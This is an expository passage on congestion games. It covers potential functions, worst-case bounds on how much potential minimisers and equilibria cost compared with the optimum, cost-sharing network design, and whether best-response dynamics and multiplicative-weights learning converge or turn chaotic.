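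Both cases require the same kind of latency on every resource. Mixing the two kinds can put the state with the lowest potential and the state with the lowest total latency as far apart as possible. Suppose two neighbours live on different streets, and each has to drive along their own. To get to town, each then either takes a private bypass, which always takes 3 minutes, or cuts through the other's street. A street with k cars has a latency of 2(k − 1) minutes, so it takes no time with one car and 2 minutes with two.

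| Who cuts through | Latency of each neighbour | Total latency | Potential Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 and 3 | 6 | 6 |
| One of them | 2 for the one who cuts through, 5 for the other | 7 | 5 |
| Both | 4 and 4 | 8 | 4 |

Cutting through saves a driver 1 minute, whatever the other does, and adds 2 minutes to the other driver's trip. Both drivers cut through at the only equilibrium, which has the lowest potential and the highest total latency. This game is a prisoner's dilemma with 2 minutes added to every latency. A lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare makes the same comparison, using a selfish choice that gives one player 1 and takes 2 from the other, and concludes that drivers at equilibrium overuse congestible roads.

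The minimisers can also coincide because of the routes available. With latencies of the form ak + b, the potential is the average of total latency and solo latency. If each player would take the same time on any of their available routes when travelling alone, solo latency is the same in every state, so the potential and half the total latency differ by a constant. Suppose four drivers choose between a road that takes k + 1 minutes and one that takes 2k. A lone driver takes 2 minutes on either road, so SC = 2Φ − 8 in every state. An equilibrium of such a game can fail to be optimal only if it does not minimise the potential. The original four-driver game is different because a lone driver takes 9 minutes on road A and 2 on road B.

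For continuous traffic there is a larger family. If every latency is a multiple of the same power of the load, c_e(x) = a_e x^d, then the potential on each road is

∫ a_e t^d dt = a_e x^(d+1)/(d + 1),

with the integral running from 0 to x. Total latency on the road is x × a_e x^d = a_e x^(d+1), so Φ = SC/(d + 1) everywhere. Equilibrium and optimal flows are therefore the same, as Wu and Möhring note. A road of constant latency beside a road of latency 2x does not qualify, because the powers are 0 and 1.

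When each road's latency is proportional to its load, the state with the lowest potential also has the lowest total latency if traffic is divisible, but it may not in an atomic game. For example, two drivers may each choose between a road that takes k minutes and one that takes 2.5k, where k is the number of drivers on that road. If both take the first road, each spends 2 minutes, and neither would switch to a road that takes 2.5. The total latency is 4 and the potential is 3. If they split up, the total latency and the potential are both 3.5. The potential is therefore lowest when both take the first road, but the total latency is lowest when they split up. If the traffic were divisible, the equilibrium and the optimum would both put five sevenths of it on the first road. The discrepancy comes from each driver's own contribution to the load. On the first road, n drivers add 1 + 2 + ... +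 n = n(n + 1)/2 to the potential, whereas the same amount of divisible traffic would add n²/2, exactly half its total latency.

Realistic latency curves usually combine a constant, the travel time on an empty road, with a term that grows with traffic, so neither condition holds exactly, but each can hold approximately. In light traffic, latencies are nearly constant. Wu and Möhring prove that as total traffic goes to zero, the ratio of equilibrium to optimal total latency tends to 1 if latencies are strictly positive and have no sudden jumps or infinitely steep stretches near zero. They also report that, for a class of latencies that includes all polynomials, the ratio tends to 1 as traffic grows without limit. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues proved this under conditions on how traffic grows between different origins and destinations, and Wu and colleagues later removed those conditions.

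If traffic in the four-driver game is divisible, the equilibrium and the optimum have similar total latencies when traffic is very light or very heavy. Up to 2.25 units, both put all traffic on road B, so their total latencies are equal. At 4.5 units, the equilibrium's total latency is a third higher than the optimum's, a difference of 10.125 minutes. Beyond that, both send any extra traffic to road A, so the difference stays the same while the total grows. At 45 units, the difference is only 2.6 per cent of the optimum's total latency.

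### An optimal equilibrium that does not minimise the potential

In the games so far where the potential minimiser was not optimal, the optimum was not an equilibrium either. But a game can also have a socially optimal equilibrium and a second equilibrium with lower potential and higher total latency, so the potential minimiser is not always the best equilibrium.

Let player 1 choose between strategies X1 and Y1, and player 2 between X2 and Y2. The resources are as follows.

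| Resource | Strategies that use it | Latency for one user | Latency for each of two users |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | X1 and X2 | 1 | 5 |
| P | X1 and Y2 | 0 | 4 |
| Q | Y1 and X2 | 0 | 4 |
| First private resource | Y1 | 4 | never shared |
| Second private resource | Y2 | 4 | never shared |

All the latencies are non-negative and rise or stay constant with load. Adding them up gives the four states:

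| State | Costs (player 1, player 2) | Total latency | Potential Φ | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2 | 5, 5 | 10 | 1 + 5 = 6 | Yes |
| Y1, Y2 | 4, 4 | 8 | 4 + 4 = 8 | Yes |
| X1, Y2 | 5, 8 | 13 | 1 + (0 + 4) + 4 = 9 | No |
| Y1, X2 | 8, 5 | 13 | 1 + (0 + 4) + 4 = 9 | No |

When both players choose X, each has a latency of 5 and would have 8 after switching alone, so neither switches. When both choose Y, each has a latency of 4 and would have 5 after switching alone, so this is also an equilibrium. The second equilibrium is the social optimum and is better for both players, but its potential is 8, compared with 6 for the first.

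At the optimum the players share no resources, so by the difference identity the potential equals the total latency. At the other equilibrium they share R, where each adds 4 to the other's latency. The potential includes only one of these two delays, so it is 6 while the total latency is 10. This omission is large enough to give the other equilibrium the lower potential, even though the optimum has the lower total latency.

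With marginal latencies, the potential ranks the two states by their total latency. The latency of R for two users rises from 5 to 9, and those of P and Q from 4 to 8. The potential is now 10 when both players choose X and 8 when both choose Y, equal to the original total latencies. But a player who switches alone from X to Y would still raise their own marginal latency from 9 to 12, so both choosing X remains an equilibrium. This illustrates Paccagnan and colleagues' point that marginal-cost charges make an optimum an equilibrium but can leave other equilibria that are not optimal.

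The price of stability of the original game is 1, because its best equilibrium is optimal. The total latency of its potential minimiser is 10/8 of the optimum, or 25 per cent higher. A potential minimiser is always an equilibrium, so any upper bound on its total latency also applies to the best equilibrium, but the bound may be pessimistic. Chandan and colleagues acknowledge that this is true of their own bound on the price of stability, which covers every equilibrium whose potential is no higher than the optimum's.

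An example like this needs either players with different options or strategies that combine several resources. Bilò and colleagues prove that if every player picks a single resource from the same list, and latencies never fall with load, all equilibria have the same potential, so every equilibrium minimises it. They say this result fails if the players' lists differ or if strategies may contain two resources. Kleer and Schäfer (2020), in *Computation and efficiency of potential function minimizers of combinatorial congestion games*, cite a similar result by Fotakis for players who share an origin and a destination. It covers networks built from single roads by placing networks side by side or attaching one road at an end.

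Even equilibria with the same potential can differ in total latency. This happens in the four-driver game if road A takes 8 minutes instead of 9. With three drivers on road B, the driver on A takes 8 minutes and would also take 8 on B, so nobody gains by switching. Nobody gains with all four on B either, since each takes 8 minutes and would take 8 on A. Both states are equilibria with a potential of 20, the lowest in the game, but their total latencies are 26 and 32 minutes. The optimum, with two drivers on each road, has a total latency of 24 minutes.

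According to *Improving the H_k-Bound on the Price of Stability* (2012), Asadpour and Saberi called the ratio of a potential minimiser's social cost to the optimum the "inefficiency ratio of stable equilibria", because potential minimisers have desirable stability properties. Kawase and Makino called it the "potential-optimal price of anarchy", and used "potential-optimal price of stability" for the ratio of the best potential minimiser. With road A at 8 minutes, the potential-optimal price of anarchy is 32/24, or about 1.33, and the potential-optimal price of stability is 26/24, or about 1.08.

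## Worst-case bounds on the latency of a potential minimiser

In the four-driver game, the potential minimiser has 23 per cent more total latency than the social optimum. The gap is larger in some other games, but the type of latency function limits how large it can be. If every latency function is a polynomial with non-negative coefficients, the limit depends only on their highest degree, not on the number of players or how their strategies overlap.

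### The bound from the potential alone

As shown earlier, Φ ≤ SC when latencies never fall with load. With polynomial latencies, the gap between the two cannot be too large. Take a resource with latency k^j and n users. It adds n × n^j = n^(j+1) to total latency, while to the potential it adds

1^j + 2^j + ... + n^j ≥ ∫₀ⁿ t^j dt = n^(j+1)/(j + 1).

The resource's total latency is therefore at most j + 1 times its contribution to the potential. A polynomial latency of degree d is a sum of such terms with j no larger than d, so in every state

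Φ ≤ SC ≤ (d + 1)Φ.

Now let s be a potential minimiser and o a social optimum. Then

SC(s) ≤ (d + 1)Φ(s) ≤ (d + 1)Φ(o) ≤ (d + 1)SC(o).

The middle step holds because s minimises the potential, and the outer steps follow from the line above. The total latency of a potential minimiser is therefore at most d + 1 times the optimum, which is a factor of two for affine latencies and three for quadratic ones. Since a potential minimiser is also an equilibrium, the price of stability is at most d + 1.

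This argument is the potential-function method, which Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues call the only known general technique for proving upper bounds on the price of stability (*The Price of Stability of Weighted Congestion Games*, 2018).

### Adding the equilibrium condition

The chain of inequalities uses only Φ(s) ≤ Φ(o), which can also hold for states that players would want to leave. Suppose ten drivers can either share a road that takes k minutes when k drivers use it or each use a private road that takes 5.5 minutes. The potential is 55 whether they all share the road (1 + 2 + ... + 10) or all use private roads (10 × 5.5), but the total latency is 100 in the first state and 55 in the second. The first state is not an equilibrium, because any driver could cut a 10-minute trip to 5.5 minutes by switching to a private road. Excluding such states lowers the bound for affine latencies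 from 2 to about 1.577.

Let each resource have latency ak + b, where a and b may differ between resources. Let x be its load at an equilibrium whose potential is no higher than the optimum's, and y its load at the optimum. Comparing the potentials gives

Σ [a x(x + 1)/2 + bx] ≤ Σ [a y(y + 1)/2 + by].

Doubling both sides and leaving only the equilibrium's total latency on the left gives the potential inequality:

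SC(x) ≤ Σ [a(y² + y − x) + b(2y − x)].

The other inequality comes from the equilibrium condition. No player gains by switching alone to the strategy they have at the optimum, and after such a switch each resource in that strategy would have at most x + 1 users. Adding up over all players counts each resource y times, so

SC(x) ≤ Σ y[a(x + 1) + b].

Multiply the equilibrium inequality by a weight ν between 0 and 1, multiply the potential inequality by 1 − ν, and add them. The right-hand side should reduce to multiples of SC(x) and SC(y). For the terms in a, it is enough that

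(1 − ν)(y² + y − x) + νy(x + 1) ≤ (ν²/4)x² + (2 − ν)y²,

which is the same as

(νx/2 − y)² + (1 − ν)x − y ≥ 0.

The terms in b cause no difficulty, since they add up to (2 − ν)y − (1 − ν)x, which is at most (2 − ν)y. So whenever the inequality for a holds at all whole-number loads,

SC(x) ≤ (ν²/4)SC(x) + (2 − ν)SC(y), and hence SC(x)/SC(y) ≤ (2 − ν)/(1 − ν²/4) = 4/(2 + ν).

With ν = 0, which ignores the equilibrium condition, this is the old bound of 2. Raising ν improves the bound until the inequality fails for some pair of loads. The pair that fails first is x = y = 1, where the inequality becomes ν² − 8ν + 4 ≥ 0. That holds up to ν = 4 − 2√3, or about 0.536, and the bound is then

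4/(6 − 2√3) = 1 + 1/√3 ≈ 1.577.

It remains to check the other pairs of loads at this weight. The expression that must not be negative can be rewritten as

((2 − √3)x − y + √3/2)² + (√3 − 1)y − 3/4.

For y ≥ 2, the part after the square is positive. For y = 0, the square alone is at least 3/4. For y = 1, the expression is a quadratic in x with zeros at 0 and 1, so it is negative only between them, where there are no whole numbers.

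Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005) introduced the idea of combining the two inequalities in *On the price of anarchy and stability of correlated equilibria*. They weighted them equally (ν = 1/2), which gives a bound of 1.6. Caragiannis, Flammini and colleagues (2011) contributed the better weight and the proof above in *Tight Bounds for Selfish and Greedy Load Balancing*.

### A game whose only equilibrium is expensive

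The bound of 1.577 cannot be improved, because Christodoulou and Koutsoupias had already built a family of games that approach it. In a five-player game from this family, each player has a home street with a latency of k minutes for k users, and a private road that takes slightly more than 9 minutes. For every ordered pair of players i and j there is also a lane with a latency of k/2.

Player i has two strategies. The direct strategy uses i's own street, i's private road and the four lanes that lead from the other players to i. The detour uses the streets of the other four players and the four lanes that lead from i to them.

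If everyone goes direct, each player has a latency of about 1 + 9 + 4 × ½ = 12. If everyone takes the detour, every street has four users, and each player has a latency of 4 × 4 + 4 × ½ = 18. If the private roads took exactly 9 minutes and m of the other four players took the detour, a player's latency would be 12 + 1.5m with either strategy. The private roads take slightly longer than that, so the detour is strictly better whatever the others do. The only equilibrium is therefore for everyone to take the detour, with a total latency of 90, against just over 60 at the optimum.

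This total latency is nearly 50 per cent above the optimum, and no equilibrium of the game has a lower one. In the family's games with more players, resources that larger groups share replace the home streets. The loads on these resources at the equilibrium are about 3.73 times their loads at the optimum, compared with 4 times in the five-player game. The ratio of the total latency at the equilibrium to that at the optimum approaches 1.577 as the number of players grows.

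### The exact value for higher degrees

The same three types of resource give the exact answer for polynomials of any degree d. Let all latencies be proportional to k^d. Each private road has one user at the optimum and none at the equilibrium, and the private roads' total latency at the optimum is A. Each lane has one user in both states, and the lanes' total latency is B in both. The streets have large loads, r times as large at the equilibrium as at the optimum. Choose units so that their total latency is 1 at the optimum, which makes it r^(d+1) at the equilibrium. Because their loads are large, the streets contribute about 1/(d + 1) of their total latency to the potential.

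The worst case makes both inequalities exact. Equal potentials in the two states require

A + B + 1/(d + 1) = B + r^(d+1)/(d + 1).

Players at the equilibrium must also be indifferent to switching. A player who switched would be alone on a private road, would be the second user of each lane, and would hardly change the load on a street. This requires

B + r^(d+1) = A + 2^d B + r^d.

Solving for A and B and substituting them into the ratio of total latencies, (B + r^(d+1))/(A + B + 1), gives

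[(d2^d + 2^d − 1)r^(d+1) − (d + 1)r^d + 1] / [(2^d + d − 1)r^(d+1) − (d + 1)r^d + d2^d − d + 1].

Christodoulou and Gairing (2016), in *Price of Stability in Polynomial Congestion Games*, proved that the price of stability for degree d is exactly the maximum of this expression over r > 1. For d = 1, the maximum is at r = 2 + √3 and equals 1 + 1/√3, as before. For d = 2, the expression is (11r³ − 3r² + 1)/(5r³ − 3r² + 7), whose maximum is about 2.36, at r ≈ 3.4. The simple bound of d + 1 is too high by about a quarter for affine and quadratic latencies, but becomes accurate for high degrees. At d = 10, the exact value is above 10.9 and the simple bound is 11.

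To show that the formula is exact, Christodoulou and Gairing needed games in which even the best equilibrium is this bad, so they constructed games with only one equilibrium. In the affine family, each player has a dominant strategy, which is best whatever the others do. This depends on the costs of both strategies rising along the same straight line as other players switch. Christodoulou and Gairing proved that games with dominant strategies cannot reach 2.36 with quadratic latencies, so they had to use a weaker condition to make the equilibrium unique.

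### Other equilibria of the same game

Across games with polynomial latencies, the worst-case ratio for a potential minimiser equals the price of stability, because the worst-case games have only one equilibrium. In a particular game, however, another equilibrium may have lower total latency than the potential minimiser, as in the earlier game where the optimum was an equilibrium.

Suppose each player picks one server from a personal list of permitted servers, and the servers have affine latencies. Caragiannis, Flammini and colleagues (2006), in the conference version of the load-balancing paper, proved that the price of stability for this class of games is 4/3. They noted that this bound does not follow from the potential inequality, because some equilibria have lower potential than the optimum but more than 4/3 times its total latency.

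Their proof instead starts from the optimum and lets players move one at a time. At each step, the mover comes from the slowest server that has a player who wants to leave. When the moves stop, the total latency is at most 4/3 of the optimal total. The earlier game with two drivers and roads that take k and 2.5k minutes shows that no smaller bound holds. As the coefficient 2.5 falls towards 2, the equilibrium total stays at 4 minutes while the optimum approaches 3.

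### The worst equilibrium

Equilibria that do not minimise the potential can be much worse. For affine latencies, the price of anarchy is 2.5, as Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005), in *The Price of Anarchy of Finite Congestion Games*, proved at the same time as Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein. The proof begins with the equilibrium inequality from above, SC(x) ≤ Σ y[a(x + 1) + b], and makes no use of the potential. For all non-negative whole numbers x and y,

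y(x + 1) ≤ (1/3)x² + (5/3)y².

Applying this to each resource gives SC(x) ≤ (1/3)SC(x) + (5/3)SC(y), and therefore SC(x) ≤ (5/2)SC(y).

Three players are enough to attain this ratio. The players are arranged in a circle, and each has a g-road and an h-road. A road with k users has latency k. Each player can use either their own two roads or the next player's g-road and both other players' h-roads. If everyone uses their own roads, each player has a latency of 2. If everyone uses the other players' roads, each g-road has one user and each h-road has two, so each player has a latency of 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. A player who switched back alone would be the second user of their g-road and the third user of their h-road, so their latency would still be 5. The state is therefore an equilibrium with 2.5 times the optimal total latency.

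The potential of this bad equilibrium is 12, while that of the optimum is 6. The optimum is also an equilibrium, since a player who deviated from it unilaterally would raise their latency from 2 minutes to 6. The game's price of stability is therefore 1, and its potential minimiser is the optimum.

Restricting players to one server each does not lower the price of anarchy. Caragiannis and colleagues constructed such games with a price of anarchy arbitrarily close to 2.5, even though the price of stability for the same class is 4/3.

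The inequality between x and y holds for any two states, even if neither is an equilibrium. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, calls proofs with this property smoothness arguments. He showed that their bounds also hold when players randomise, and that they apply to the average total latency over time when players use learning rules that leave them no regret about any fixed strategy.

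The gap between the best and worst equilibria widens quickly as the degree d increases. Let Φ_d be the positive solution of x^(d+1) = (x + 1)^d; Φ_d grows roughly as d/ln d. According to Christodoulou and colleagues, the price of anarchy is Φ_d^(d+1) when players may have unequal weights, and it grows similarly when weights are equal. The value for unequal weights is about 2.62 for affine latencies and 9.91 for quadratic ones.

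The much lower figures for the price of stability depend on players having equal weights, because the proof method needs a potential function. Christodoulou and colleagues proved that with unequal weights the best equilibrium can be almost as bad as the worst, and that the price of stability grows at least as fast as (Φ_d/2)^(d+1). In the games they used, the players' weights form a geometric sequence, so the heaviest player weighs far more than the lightest.

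The same paper also considers players of equal weight who switch only if their current latency is more than α times their latency after switching. For α between 1 and d + 1, some state from which no player switches has at most (d + 1)/α times the optimal total latency. At α = d + 1, the optimum itself is such a state, so no player there could cut their latency by more than a factor of d + 1 by switching alone.

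### Pigou's two roads

For divisible traffic, the worst case with affine latencies is a network with only two roads, named after the economist Arthur Pigou. One unit of traffic chooses between a road that always takes 1 hour and a road that takes x hours when it carries an amount x. The second road is never slower than the first, so at equilibrium all the traffic uses it, and the total latency is 1. If only x units use it, the total is

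(1 − x) + x²,

which is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. The ratio is 4/3. The four-driver network had the same ratio at 4.5 units of divisible traffic because it is then Pigou's network in different units.

No network with affine latencies has a higher ratio. Let x now be the equilibrium flow and y the optimal flow. The equilibrium inequality now has no "+ 1", because a negligible traveller adds nothing to the load:

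SC(x) ≤ Σ y(ax + b).

Since (x/2 − y)² ≥ 0, we have xy ≤ x²/4 + y². Hence SC(x) ≤ (1/4)SC(x) + SC(y), so SC(x) ≤ (4/3)SC(y). Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis, in *On the performance of approximate equilibria in congestion games*, trace the equilibrium inequality to Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten and the bound of 4/3 to Roughgarden and Tardos.

All equilibria have the same total latency. Suppose x and y are both equilibria. Both minimise the continuous potential, so Φ(y) − Φ(x) = 0. As shown earlier, this difference is at least Σ c(x)(y − x), which is at least zero, so both inequalities hold with equality. On each road, the area under the latency curve between the two loads must then equal c(x)(y − x). If latencies never fall as load increases, this is possible only when the curve is flat between the two loads. Every road, and therefore every trip, takes equally long in both equilibria.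 So 4/3 is the exact bound for the potential minimiser, the best equilibrium and the worst equilibrium.

With a latency of x^d on the second road, the equilibrium total is still 1. The optimum has (d + 1)^(−1/d) units on that road and a total of 1 − d/(d + 1)^(1+1/d). The ratio of the two totals is again the worst possible for polynomial latencies of degree d. The table compares it with the bounds for atomic games.

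| Degree d | Simple bound for atomic potential minimisers, d + 1 | Exact bound for atomic potential minimisers | Exact bound for all non-atomic equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.577 | 1.333 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.361 | 1.626 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.322 | 1.896 |
| 4 | 5 | 4.398 | 2.151 |

### Shared fixed costs

The potential-function method also works for the network links of Anshelevich and colleagues, which become cheaper with use. If link e has a fixed cost f_e, each of its k users pays f_e/k. The total cost is the sum of f_e over the links in use, because the users of each link pay for it exactly once. The link's contribution to the potential is

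f_e(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n_e),

which is at least f_e if anyone uses the link. With n players in the game, it is at most f_e H_n, where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n. So the inequalities are

SC ≤ Φ ≤ H_n SC,

and for a potential minimiser s and an optimum o,

SC(s) ≤ Φ(s) ≤ Φ(o) ≤ H_n SC(o).

Unlike the bound for polynomials, this one increases with the number of players, though slowly. It is about 5.2 for a hundred players and 14.4 for a million.

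A game given by Anshelevich and colleagues attains the bound in the limit. In the four-player version, each player needs a connection from a common source to their own destination. They can share a link that costs 12.1, split equally among its users, or buy private links that cost 12, 6, 4 and 3. The optimum is for everyone to share, at a total cost of 12.1. Each player's share is then 3.025, so the fourth player leaves for the private link at 3. The remaining shares rise to about 4.03, and the third player leaves to pay 4. The second player then leaves a share of 6.05 to pay 6, and the first leaves a cost of 12.1 to pay 12. Each player saves at most 0.1 by leaving, but the total cost rises from 12.1 to 25.

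No other equilibrium exists, because whenever some players share the link, the one with the lowest-cost private link would reduce their cost by switching to it. The ratio of the equilibrium cost to the optimal cost is 25/12.1, or about 2.07, and it approaches H_4 = 25/12 as the cost of the shared link falls towards 12. With n players and private links that cost 1, 1/2, ..., 1/n, the ratio approaches H_n as the cost of the shared link falls towards 1.

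The worst equilibrium can be much more expensive. In another game from Anshelevich and colleagues, n players choose between two parallel links that cost 1 and n. If all use the expensive link, each pays 1. Nobody gains by switching alone, because a lone user of the cheap link would also pay 1. The total cost is n times the optimum.

The construction that attains H_n requires one-way links. In a two-way network, the first three players could travel over the fourth player's link, which costs 3, and then back through the free links that join the shared link to each destination. All four players would then pay only for that link. The bound H_n still applies to two-way networks, but Christodoulou and colleagues described finding the exact price of stability there as a long-standing open problem. In *The Price of Stability for Undirected Broadcast Network Design*, Bilò, Flammini and Moscardelli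 settled an important special case by showing that the price of stability stays below a fixed constant, however many players there are, when every node of the network is a player who wants a connection to the same source.

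## What the potential shows about best-response dynamics

A bound on potential minimisers is useful only if players reach a minimiser. This depends on how they revise their choices, especially whether they move one at a time.

### Why one-at-a-time moves must end

As shown earlier, when one player lowers their own cost by switching strategies while the others stay put, Φ falls by the same amount, so play can never return to an earlier state. There are finitely many states, so the switching must stop, and it can stop only at an equilibrium.

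Any sequence of moves in which each player who moves lowers their own cost must end, which Monderer and Shapley called the finite improvement property. Players need not find their best strategy, as they would in best-response dynamics, because any improvement lowers Φ. They may also move in any order, as long as some player who can gain eventually gets a turn. However, reaching an equilibrium can take an enormous number of moves.

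A Lyapunov function is a quantity that falls at every step of a process until the process stops. Φ is a Lyapunov function for improving moves made one at a time. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues note in *The route to chaos in routing games* (2019) that proofs of convergence in congestion games typically rely on Φ. But whether Φ keeps falling depends on the process as well as the game, so it may rise if the same players revise their choices in a different way.

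### Descent from the social optimum

Suppose a traffic authority assigns the four drivers to the optimum, two on each road, and then lets them choose their own roads. The two drivers on road A move to road B one after the other. The potential falls from 24 to 21 and then to 20, while total latency rises from 26 to 27 and then to 32.

Balcan, Blum and Mansour state in *The Price of Uncertainty* that best-response dynamics starting from a social optimum end at an equilibrium, so they multiply total cost by at least the price of stability.

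The potential also limits the damage. The simple bound of d + 1 for potential minimisers uses only the fact that their potential is no higher than the optimum's. The same argument therefore applies whenever improving moves lead from a state s to a state t. For polynomial latencies of degree d with non-negative coefficients, it gives

SC(t) ≤ (d + 1)SC(s).

With affine latencies, improving moves can therefore never more than double the total latency, however long they continue.

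Play can still pass through states that are worse than any equilibrium. Balcan and colleagues show this with a game in which players maximize benefits instead of minimizing costs. In a version with 99 traders, numbered 2 to 100, trader i can use a private site worth 1/i or a shared site whose users split a total value of 1 equally. Everyone starts at their private site, for a total benefit of about 4.19. The traders then revise their choices in numerical order. Trader i finds i − 2 others at the shared site and moves there, because 1/(i − 1) is more than 1/i. After everyone has moved, the total benefit is only 1, although it is about 4.5 at every equilibrium. Further revisions would eventually lead to one of those equilibria.

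The finite improvement argument also assumes that latency functions stay the same from one move to the next. If weather or roadworks change them slightly each day, each day's game has its own potential, and a move that lowers today's potential may raise yesterday's. Balcan and colleagues found that in games with linear latencies, these changes raise total cost only modestly if a random player makes a best reply at each step, but that small fluctuations can make total cost grow exponentially if players accept any improvement.

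### Where a descent stops

Improving moves end at a local minimum of Φ, a state whose potential no single player can lower by switching. The order of moves can affect which local minimum they reach. In the earlier game with two equilibria, each player chooses X or Y. The potential is 6 if both choose X, 8 if both choose Y and 9 if their choices differ. Suppose player 1 starts with X and player 2 with Y. If player 2 moves first, they switch to X, which lowers their own latency by 3, and play stops at the equilibrium with potential 6 and total latency 10. If player 1 moves first, they switch to Y, which lowers their own latency by 1, and play stops at the social optimum, with potential 8 and total latency 8.

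Some equilibria are so fragile that players are unlikely to stay in them. In the three-player game with a price of anarchy of 2.5, the bad equilibrium has a potential of 12, the highest in the game. One player can switch back to their own two roads without gaining or losing time. A second player can then save 2 minutes by doing the same, and the third can then save 4. Piliouras and colleagues prove that standard worst-case examples for the price of anarchy are fragile in the same way. Under a broad class of smooth learning rules, the starting points that lead to the bad equilibrium have measure zero, so a randomly chosen start would almost surely lead elsewhere. They conclude that the price of anarchy gives too much weight to states that learning players would avoid.

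This fragility comes from an exact tie, though, which a small change to the game removes. Suppose each player's own pair of roads also includes a private stretch that always takes 0.1 minutes. A player who switches away from the bad equilibrium while the others stay now travels 0.1 minutes longer, so small disturbances no longer start a descent. The total latency at this equilibrium is 15 minutes, about 2.38 times the optimum of 6.3. Equilibria almost as bad as the worst case can therefore be stable, even if few starting points lead to them.

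### When players move at the same time

Rosenthal's equation compares two states that differ in one player's strategy, so it does not apply when several players switch together. Suppose two drivers choose between two identical roads. Each road takes no time if one driver uses it and 10 minutes if both do. If both drivers start on road A, each expects to save 10 minutes by moving to road B. If only one moves, the potential falls from 10 to 0 and neither driver has a reason to move again. If both move, the potential stays at 10 and each has the same reason to move back, so they can keep switching together forever.

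Each driver correctly forecast the effect of moving alone. If we split the joint move into two steps, the potential falls by 10 when one driver leaves and rises by 10 when the other follows.

If all four drivers in the four-driver game start on road A and move simultaneously, they reach the equilibrium in one step, because B is quicker for each of them whatever the others do. Six drivers on the same roads never reach equilibrium this way. All six start on A, see that B would take 2 minutes, and move. Road B then takes 12 minutes, so all six return to A. Total latency alternates between 54 and 72 minutes, compared with 50 at equilibrium, where four drivers use B and two use A.

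### Learning in large steps

Drivers may react less abruptly than in best-response dynamics. Under the multiplicative weights update, a standard learning rule, each player assigns a probability to every strategy. After each round, the player multiplies each probability by a factor that is smaller for strategies with higher cost, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. A learning rate ε between 0 and 1 determines how sharply the player reacts.

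*Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) compares two versions of the update rule. The linear version multiplies the weight of a strategy with cost C by 1 − εC, and the exponential version multiplies it by (1 − ε)^C. The two factors are almost equal when ε is small, but not when it is large.

In their simplest example, two players choose between two roads with latency k/2, and ε is 1 − e^(−10), just below 1. Suppose both players choose road 1 with the same probability x. Under the exponential version, the next value of x is

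x / [x + (1 − x)e^(10x − 5)].

If x is about 0.145, it moves to about 0.855 and then back to 0.145. Palaiopanos and colleagues prove that almost every shared starting probability leads to this cycle, in which both players usually choose the same road. Under the linear version, x moves from 0.145 to almost exactly 1/2 in one step and stays close to it. The value 1/2 is an equilibrium in randomised strategies, but it is inefficient because the players still choose the same road half the time.

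When one road takes 1.4 times as long as the other and ε is even closer to 1, the exponential version can become chaotic. It then has cycles of every length and an uncountable set of starting points from which any two paths keep coming arbitrarily close together and moving apart again.

The linear version, by contrast, converges in every congestion game. Palaiopanos and colleagues prove that it lowers the expected value of Φ at every step until play comes to rest, even when all players revise at once and use different learning rates. The only condition on the rates is that the factors 1 − εC stay positive. They write the expected potential as a constant minus a polynomial with non-negative coefficients, and an inequality of Baum and Eagon shows that the linear update increases this polynomial. If every strategy starts with positive probability and the resting points are isolated, play converges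 to an equilibrium, which may be randomised.

For continuous traffic, Chotibut and colleagues study the exponential version on two roads whose latencies are proportional to their loads. Let x be the share of traffic on one road and b its equilibrium share. After each round, x becomes

x / [x + (1 − x)e^(a(x − b))].

With b = 1/2 and a = 10, this is the same formula as in the two-player example. If the two coefficients of proportionality add up to 1, a equals N ln(1/(1 − ε)), where N is the total traffic. More traffic therefore has the same effect as a higher learning rate.

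By this formula, if x differs from b by a small amount δ, the next update moves it back by about ab(1 − b)δ. The error shrinks when ab(1 − b) is below 2, but above 2 the correction overshoots so far that the error grows. With two identical roads, the critical value of a is 8, so at a learning rate of 1 per cent, the equilibrium is stable only up to about 796 units of traffic.

Above that threshold, traffic on identical roads settles into a cycle of two states. At a = 10, the average total latency is 50 per cent above the optimum. As a grows, almost all the traffic switches from one road to the other each day, and average total latency approaches twice the optimum. Yet the equilibrium of this game is optimal, so its price of anarchy is 1. If the equilibrium does not split traffic evenly, enough traffic always leads to chaos. Whether traffic is cyclic or chaotic, the average share on each road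 over time is exactly its equilibrium share, so traffic counts averaged over many days would not show the instability.

Piliouras and colleagues extend the result to identical roads with latency x^p, where average total latency can approach 2^p times the optimum, or 16 times for p = 4. *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026) proves that chaos also occurs with one congestible road and one road of fixed latency, as in the four-driver network. Only the product of the step size and the latencies matters there, so measuring latencies in seconds instead of minutes has the same effect as multiplying the step size by 60.

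Differences between drivers do not always smooth out these swings. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, prove that chaos can arise even in a large and diverse population. However, in *Unpredictable Dynamics in Congestion Games* (2022), Bielawski and colleagues show that chaos on two resources may disappear if players give less weight to older outcomes.

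In all of these models, players revise their choices in every round and know what each road would have cost them. The models show that a potential does not guarantee convergence, but they do not establish that commuters behave this way.

### When learning does converge

Small steps restore the potential argument. As the steps of the multiplicative weights update become very small, learning approaches a continuous process called the replicator dynamic. Let p be the probability that a player gives to a strategy, c the strategy's expected cost and ĉ the player's average cost. The probability p then changes at the rate −p(c − ĉ), and the expected potential falls at the rate

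Σ p(c − ĉ)²,

summed over all players and strategies. For each player, this sum is the variance of cost across strategies. It is zero only when every strategy the player uses has the same expected cost, so the expected potential is a Lyapunov function again.

This limit can be a poor guide to learning in larger steps. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2025) examines three models of learning and evolution that all approach the replicator dynamic. With larger steps, the models can behave very differently, even in symmetric games with two players and two strategies.

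The largest safe learning rate depends on the game. On identical roads with latency x^p, it shrinks roughly as 1/N^p. Piliouras and colleagues argue that players cannot be expected to tune their learning so precisely, because they would need to know the total traffic and the shape of the latency curve. Players could instead lower their learning rate over time, but Chotibut and colleagues argue that play may remain chaotic for a very long time before the rate is low enough, and may never settle if traffic keeps growing.

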